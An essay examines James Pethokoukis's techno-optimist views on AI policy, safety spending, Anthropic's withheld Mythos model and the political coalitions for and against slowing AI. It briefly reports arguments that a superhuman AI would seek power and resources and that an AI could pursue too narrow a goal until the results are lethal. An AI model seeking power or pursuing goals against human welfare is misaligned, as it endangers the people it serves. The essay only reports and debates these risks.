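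Pethokoukis takes what he calls a "deeper critique" from Andreessen, quoting a 2023 blog post in which Andreessen says that AI "doesn't *want*" anything, has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. Pethokoukis agrees that safety researchers too often treat AI as if it had human-like drives. The criticism fits some popular fears, but it misses most of what Growiec and Prettner describe. They list five ways things could go wrong, including an AI that pursues too narrow a definition of human welfare, one that lets the side effects of growth build up until they are lethal, and one that stops working after people have forgotten how to run things without it. None of these requires malice or a survival instinct, just as a chess program doesn't need desires to beat people.

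Even so, Pethokoukis says that "a federally funded moonshot on AI safety might be warranted", and notes that he had said so in his 2023 book. Growiec and Prettner put spending on AI safety in 2020 at $50 million. Jones, in another paper that Pethokoukis cites, thinks governments should spend at least 1 percent of economic output on it each year, which would be $300 billion for an American economy of roughly $30 trillion. Pethokoukis supports "*some* increased amount" but gives no figure. For now, he recommends proceeding carefully and adjusting as the technology develops, which is close to the learning by doing that Asparouhova attributed to e/acc.

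He has also given much space to people more worried about AI than he is. Personal Learnings' *Faster, Please!*, an index of his newsletter, summarises three such interviews from 2025. In January, Ord told him that AI was still the largest existential risk. In May, Dan Hendrycks explained a deterrence strategy in which rival states would sabotage any country's attempt to dominate through AI. In October, James Miller, an economist who puts the chance of doom above 90 percent, argued that anything smarter than people would seek power and resources whatever its goals.

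Interviewing these people doesn't commit Pethokoukis to their views, but Miller's argument ought to trouble him most because Miller also believes in free markets. Miller describes extinction risk as a negative externality, a harm to people outside the transaction, like pollution. A company that builds a dangerous system keeps the profits but exposes everyone to the risk. Pethokoukis had accused the manifesto's critics of not knowing their economics textbooks, which generally treat externalities as a reason for government to intervene.

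These views are hard to reconcile with the manifesto, in which Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the enemies. Pethokoukis argued in January 2025 that faster progress reduces existential risk, which is inconsistent with treating the idea itself as an enemy. He had also taken up the subject before he endorsed the manifesto, since his book had already suggested the safety moonshot. The most likely explanation is that he meant "yet to find it" as a host's compliment and read the list of enemies loosely. He doesn't criticise Andreessen in either of the 2025 essays.

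### Mythos and the report card

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would not yet release its new model, Mythos, to the public. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* recounts that internal tests had shown Mythos could find and exploit security flaws throughout the digital economy. Some Trump administration officials then pressed for a system like the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA), in which companies would have to pass independent, government-supervised tests before releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time.

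Pethokoukis's one-word response was "Yikes". In May, Pethokoukis (2026) wrote in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* that it hardly mattered for policy whether Anthropic had exaggerated, because Mythos had already changed the political debate. Vice President Vance had summoned the heads of AI companies to ask how small-town banks, hospitals and water utilities could defend themselves. According to Personal Learnings, Pethokoukis argues that existing law already covers most uses of AI and that approval requirements would entrench the largest companies. He would instead require AI developers to disclose their safety practices and have outsiders verify them.

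The proposal fits his rule about the burden of proof. An FDA-style system would apply the precautionary principle, whereas a report card would require the company to show what precautions it took but let it release the model without permission. There is also a practical argument that a clinical trial can measure how well a drug works for its few intended uses, but no examiner could test a general-purpose model in advance on the countless tasks people use it for.

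But Mythos is a difficult case for a report card. Disclosure works best when the people at risk are also the customers, who can read the grades and buy something else. A water utility threatened by hackers doesn't choose which model the hackers use. Anthropic held Mythos back voluntarily, but a less careful company could publish a poor report card and release an equally dangerous model the same day. Disclosure might still deter that company by leading to lawsuits or the loss of business customers, but slowly. An approval system could stop the release, though it would also delay many harmless ones.

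Washington soon showed that it could act without either system. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export restrictions on Mythos and its public derivative, Fable 5, which blocked all access to both, according to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*. It lifted them on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. For those 18 days Anthropic needed government permission to offer the models, and no statute set out how to get it. An opponent of FDA-style approval could reasonably prefer a published procedure to restrictions imposed in this way.

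The mandatory report card is a light rule, but Pethokoukis is still asking government to compel something that Andreessen treats as part of the problem. The manifesto's list of enemies includes risk management and "trust and safety", the usual name for the work that such a report would grade.

### A deliberate slowdown

By the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had published a scenario called AI 2040. Its preferred plan is a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, replied with a mock-legal maxim, *absurdum in uno, absurdum in omnibus*, meaning that if one key premise is absurd, a reader may dismiss the whole.

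Pethokoukis accepts that superintelligence is possible. In his summary for Faster, Please!, he says it could happen "sooner rather than later" and that people should think hard now about the consequences. But he finds the scenario's economics absurd. In the scenario, the American economy grows by 50 percent in 2032 and then by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12 percent. The five years of doubling alone would make the economy 32 times larger. Pethokoukis thinks a public backlash would prevent anything of the kind, and points out that Rhode Island had just regulated self-checkout machines to protect jobs.

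The growth figures deserve scepticism, but his maxim goes too far. A treaty would reduce the danger from superintelligence only if the danger is real and China would comply, and neither depends on growth in 2035. If politics and physical bottlenecks hold growth down, they also shrink the benefits of reaching superintelligence early, which weakens the case for hurrying.

Pethokoukis has changed his view of whether a slowdown will happen more than his view of whether it should. In *FP! Week In Review #43* on 2 August, Pethokoukis (2026) repeated that he favoured continued progress and had been "deeply skeptical" that government would do much to delay it. His reasons included competition with China, political polarisation, AI's potential benefits and the Trump administration's inability to manage a major governance effort. He also did not expect profit-seeking companies to slow down on their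 own. But more than a thousand people in the industry had signed a letter asking Washington to help "deliberately pace the frontier". He read the letter as a sign that the companies recognise a collective action problem, in which each might go slower if the others did but none will go first.

He wondered whether such letters, together with warnings from chief executives and hostility to data centres, might lead the industry to slow down deliberately. He suggested that forecasters on Metaculus and the prediction market Kalshi kept moving their dates for human-level AI later, despite frequent news of rapid progress, perhaps because they already expected this. But they could also have adopted a stricter idea of what counts as human-level.

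In 2023 Pethokoukis called it an obvious truth that slowing AI leads to deaths. In August 2026 he described a slowdown as possible and its causes as understandable, without mentioning murder or preventable deaths. He still does not want one. On 21 September, in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) attributed calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to an aversion to risk and disruption. That may well be true of some people who want a ban, but Miller came to fear superintelligence through free-market economics.

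## What his case shows about political coalitions over AI

In *The Conservative Futurist*, Pethokoukis argues that the division between Up Wing and Down Wing matters more for America's future than the one between left and right. He repeated the passage in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*. In the book, he also imagines a "Progress and Prosperity Party". According to Robert Bellafiore's review in The New Atlantis, it would unite voters for George W. Bush and Mitt Romney with voters for Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton.

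For such a party to work, attitudes to technology would have to cut across the existing parties, and people who agree about reactors and housing would mostly have to agree about AI too. By late 2026 the politics of AI did cut across the parties, but allies on reactors and housing often disagreed about AI.

### The axis and its critics

In their 2023 interview, Andreessen told Pethokoukis that if he knew someone's opinion on nuclear power, he basically knew all their other political views, including those on Israel and Palestine. Pethokoukis agreed that the nuclear question gets you "about 90 percent of the way there" and added Social Security reform to the list. They were partly joking, but if they were right, there could be no Progress and Prosperity Party, because Up Wing and Down Wing would be the old parties under new names and neither could recruit from the other.

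The labels are also lopsided, because Pethokoukis calls Down Wingers "doomsters" and few people would describe themselves that way. A safety researcher who hopes AI will cure cancer but wants more testing first is hardly a doomster. Left and right have lasted partly because most people on each side accept the label. Pethokoukis could define his axis neutrally as the amount of safety evidence a person wants before going ahead. But the same person may want a lot of evidence about AI and very little about apartment blocks, so the neutral version would no longer sort people into two camps.

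Virginia Postrel, a libertarian journalist and former editor of Reason, made a similar distinction in her 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. She told The UnPopulist that "dynamists" value learning above all, while "stasists" value stability or control. Stasists include reactionaries, who want a society that stays the same or returns to an imagined past, and technocrats, who want progress but insist on deciding in advance what it will look like. Kabaservice (2025), in *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel*, credits her with anticipating much of what abundance liberals now argue. Postrel and Pethokoukis discussed the pitfalls of top-down innovation on his podcast in January 2025, according to *FP! Week In Review #45*.

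Postrel's category of technocrats is useful for understanding the debate over AI because many people who want to slow AI down also want to have it eventually. Even the AI Futures Project, which proposes a delay until 2040, thinks people can't prevent superintelligence permanently, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Postrel would class that plan as technocratic and someone who wants no further AI as a reactionary. Pethokoukis's axis puts both in the Down Wing, even though he could bargain with the AI Futures Project over dates and tests but would have nothing to offer the reactionary.

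Bellafiore objects that the axis is only about means. He sees politics as conflict over ends that people cannot all achieve together. His example is the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American semiconductor factories. The Commerce Department made child care a condition of the subsidies, which helps some workers but makes the factories harder to build. New technology also creates conflicts, such as those over surveillance, AI-generated pornography or artificial wombs. Many religious conservatives think some of these things are wrong however safe they are, and Bellafiore reads Pethokoukis as reducing that objection to an "innate aversion to risk and uncertainty". Pethokoukis later explained calls to ban superintelligence in much the same way.

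Bellafiore also finds little in the book that is conservative, because its programme would suit many Democrats and it treats the past mainly as something to escape. Pethokoukis's best answer is that he wants to conserve institutions. He told HumanProgress that conservative futurism is "not nostalgia for the 1950s". That explains the label but doesn't settle any of Bellafiore's questions, since a liberal democracy with a market economy could either permit or ban artificial wombs.

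*Standing Beside History, Yelling 'Go!'*, a review in The Dispatch, was more sympathetic. The reviewer worked at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours many of the same policies, and had once been Pethokoukis's junior colleague at AEI. But the reviewer doubted that "a coalition exists or can be built" on techno-optimism and free markets. Silicon Valley figures and cultural conservatives had common enemies, but they disagreed about genetically modified children, vaccines and even food-delivery apps. The reviewer thought supporters would have to argue for each technology separately. Conservatives may welcome video calls, which let people work from home and move from blue cities to red-state suburbs, but they would be very hard to persuade about artificial wombs.

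### Ezra Klein and the abundance movement

Klein should have been easy to recruit, since Pethokoukis had named him as like-minded in 2022. But in a New York Times column of 26 October 2023, Klein called Andreessen's outlook "reactionary futurism", meaning that it combined a reactionary's view of modern society with a futurist's hopes. The blog post *Ezra Klein on Andreesen's Reactionary Futurism* (2023) quotes the passage. Pethokoukis told Andreessen that the column was "super frustrating" because Klein had dismissed decades of harmful regulation as an overcorrection. Pethokoukis had thought they could work together on nuclear energy and housing density, but he was now "not sure [Klein] wants to work with me".

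Andreessen was kinder about Klein. He said he gave people copies of Klein's essay on "everything-bagel liberalism", which criticised Democrats for loading the CHIPS Act with social conditions such as child care. Bellafiore had used the same law to show that politics is unavoidable. Klein may well be right that the conditions slow the factories, but somebody still has to decide whether child care is worth the delay.

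In 2024 Klein invited Pethokoukis on to his own podcast, and The New York Times' *A Conservative Futurist and a Supply-Side Liberal Walk Into a Podcast …* shows how much they had in common. Both thought America had made nuclear power much too hard to build. Both wanted more public money for research and bolder ways of spending it. Klein blamed liberals for trusting too much in process, and conservatives for mocking failed projects until civil servants became afraid to take risks. He noted that the federal loan programme that backed Solyndra, a solar company that later collapsed, had also saved Tesla. Pethokoukis admitted that he had seen Solyndra as one more government failure. He said he was more tolerant of failure now, but that most people on the right were not.

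Klein and Pethokoukis disagreed about why growth had slowed. Klein asked why no other rich country had raced ahead if American policy mistakes in the 1970s were to blame. France relies far more on nuclear power, but it doesn't have wildly abundant energy. Pethokoukis replied that other countries had made their own mistakes, and that research had become harder everywhere. Klein thought people in many countries had disliked what growth was building, including the pollution and the ugliness. Pethokoukis called this a matter of personal preference. Klein answered that homeowners who like their brownstones act on that preference when they stop developers from replacing brownstones with apartment buildings. Like Bellafiore, he pointed out that people disagree about which future they want as well as how fast to reach it.

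Pethokoukis and Klein disagreed most sharply over AI. Pethokoukis wanted government to rely on existing law, think hard about specific uses and otherwise let AI develop as the internet had in the 1990s. Klein thought government could steer it, for example by keeping AI out of personalised advertising or offering $3 billion prizes for scientific goals. He also argued that accelerationists would slow AI down. If people like Andreessen were in charge, he said, a single terrible accident would bring aggressive regulation, because nobody would trust them. He had found in his reporting that members of Congress held back from regulating partly because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed careful.

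Pethokoukis replied that early rules would probably be wrong and that Congress would probably not fix them. Problems with the National Environmental Policy Act had appeared soon after it passed and had still not been fixed. Klein countered that, by Pethokoukis's own account, fear after a few accidents had choked off nuclear power, and that telling people not to be afraid would not work. Pethokoukis said that fast growth makes people more confident and less averse to risk. Klein pointed out that the backlash of the 1970s had followed a long boom. Pethokoukis conceded that people become more willing to give up growth "at a certain point", but hoped they had learned from the fifty years since.

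Klein made the stronger argument in that exchange. Pethokoukis was counting on growth to make the public accept risk, but his own theory is that a country has to accept risk before it can grow quickly. Later events have weakened Klein's theory too. Anthropic did much as he recommended when it held back Mythos in April 2026, but some officials still pressed for a licensing system because the model's abilities frightened them and the company's caution did not reassure them enough.

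In September 2026, Pethokoukis complained that "AI techno-panic" had gained acceptance in the abundance movement. He found supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence across the political spectrum and thought such calls were inevitable. Eighteen days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had become the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

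Sanders is a democratic socialist rather than an abundance liberal, but his bill with Casar shows what a ban might mean in law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would call that human-level AI. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. A supporter of abundance could oppose a ban that broad and still want the regulator.

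Some critics further left think the movement is too fond of AI. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* describes a "deep techno-optimist, pro-AI undercurrent" in it, citing the founder of a centrist advocacy group who had recently lobbied for the AI industry. Both complaints could be accurate, because abundance liberals came together over housing, energy and infrastructure, and they could agree on those without agreeing about AI.

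### Conservatives against AI

In July 2026 the magazine Compact published "The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here", an essay by Gregory Conti, who teaches politics at Princeton. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI*, read it as arguing that conservatives should oppose current and future advances in AI. "I couldn't disagree more," he wrote, noting that he had written a book on the subject. He described Compact as a home for postliberal thinkers, who reject free-market liberalism and would use the state to protect tradition and community. He quoted Stephanie Slade of Reason, who had called the magazine part of a "united illiberal front".

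Placing Conti among the postliberals fits Pethokoukis's definition of conservatism, under which anyone who rejects market liberalism is attacking what conservatives should defend. But that definition only settles who may call themselves conservative. Many Republican voters care more about family, church and steady work than about market capitalism, and they can reasonably ask how AI will affect those things. The Dispatch's reviewer had already noticed that the book offered little to workers harmed by new technology, although Pethokoukis acknowledges in it that early industrialisation badly hurt some workers.

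Some prominent conservatives have gone further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the signatories include Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative commentator Glenn Beck, as well as Susan Rice, who was Obama's national security adviser. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it. This is milder than a permanent ban, but it puts the burden of proof on the developer, so by Pethokoukis's test all the signatories are Down Wing.

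Pethokoukis was therefore right that technology can unite people across the parties, although this alliance formed to resist the technology he is most excited about. The alliance also fits poorly with his claim, in a newsletter issue on frontier models, that the interests that once presented climate change as an extinction threat were now saying the same of AI. That may describe some environmental groups, but it hardly describes Bannon or Beck. His later phrase, "across the political spectrum", is more accurate.

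### The tech right and Trump

Andreessen at first hoped for support from both parties. He told Pethokoukis in 2023 that he had tried to keep the manifesto from being overtly right-wing, that several Democrats had praised it, and that readers could see it as the economic policy of Bill Clinton and Al Gore. He thought much of the right in Washington distrusted the technology industry. In July 2024 he and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump. They were part of the tech right, the investors and founders who moved towards the Republican Party in the 2020s.

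The alliance did not win over the Republican Party. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, so almost every Republican senator voted against something much of the industry wanted. A year later, Trump's Commerce Department temporarily blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos, so his backers in the tech right had not won a general rule that American companies may release models without permission. This doesn't mean Trump had turned on them, because Anthropic was never part of the tech right.

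Pethokoukis has been cooler towards Trump, whose administration he criticised in 2026 over science and its ability to govern AI. The Dispatch's reviewer had noted that right-wing techno-optimists are far more comfortable with state action than Pethokoukis is. Tech investors can accept tariffs or subsidies if the deals suit them, but these are harder to accept for someone whose conservatism is largely a belief in free markets.

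Neither party has taken up Operation Warp Speed, the Up Wing achievement that Pethokoukis and Klein both admire most. The programme, which sped up Covid vaccines, began under Trump. Klein was baffled that Trump did not campaign on repeating it and that Democrats had not adopted the idea. Even after the pandemic, Klein had found hardly any constituency for a new vaccine programme. Pethokoukis said he would love either party to claim Warp Speed as proof of what government and business can do together. If millions of voters cared about the Up Wing as such, some politician would probably have claimed it.

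### Where the camps agree and disagree

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. Common Dreams reported that surveys also found solid majorities in all parties against building data centres near their homes, and described the issue as dominating the election season. On 11 September Pethokoukis had published an article headlined "Affordability, Not AI, Is Most Likely to Be the Big 2026 Election Issue". People can worry about AI without basing their vote on it, so he may have been right about the election even if most voters disagree with him about how fast AI should develop.

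Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may also want more reactors, cheaper housing and a bigger research budget, so the poll doesn't mean that two-thirds of Americans are Down Wing. Such combinations of views make a broad Up Wing party hard to build but allow narrower alliances. Pethokoukis can work with Klein on nuclear permits and research while opposing him on AI rules. He can also join e/acc in opposing licensing while defending public science. In the table, "mixed" marks a camp with no agreed position.

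| | Easier nuclear permits | More public R&D | Government approval of frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| e/acc and its allies | For: Andreessen blames precaution for the lack of nuclear power | Mixed: Andreessen expects markets to create the wealth that pays for research | Against: the founders' *Notes* reject top-down control |
| Pethokoukis | For, as he told Klein in The New York Times | For, with reform of how agencies spend it, in the same interview | Against: his "report card" would require disclosure instead |
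| Abundance liberals | For: Klein, in The New York Times | For: Klein, with less process and more tolerance of failure | Mixed: The New Republic finds them pro-AI, while Pethokoukis finds panic among them |
| Postliberal right | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed: Conti opposes further advances altogether, according to Pethokoukis |
| AI safety advocates | Mixed | Mixed | Mostly for strong controls: delay until 2040 in Axios, a conditional ban in Transformer |
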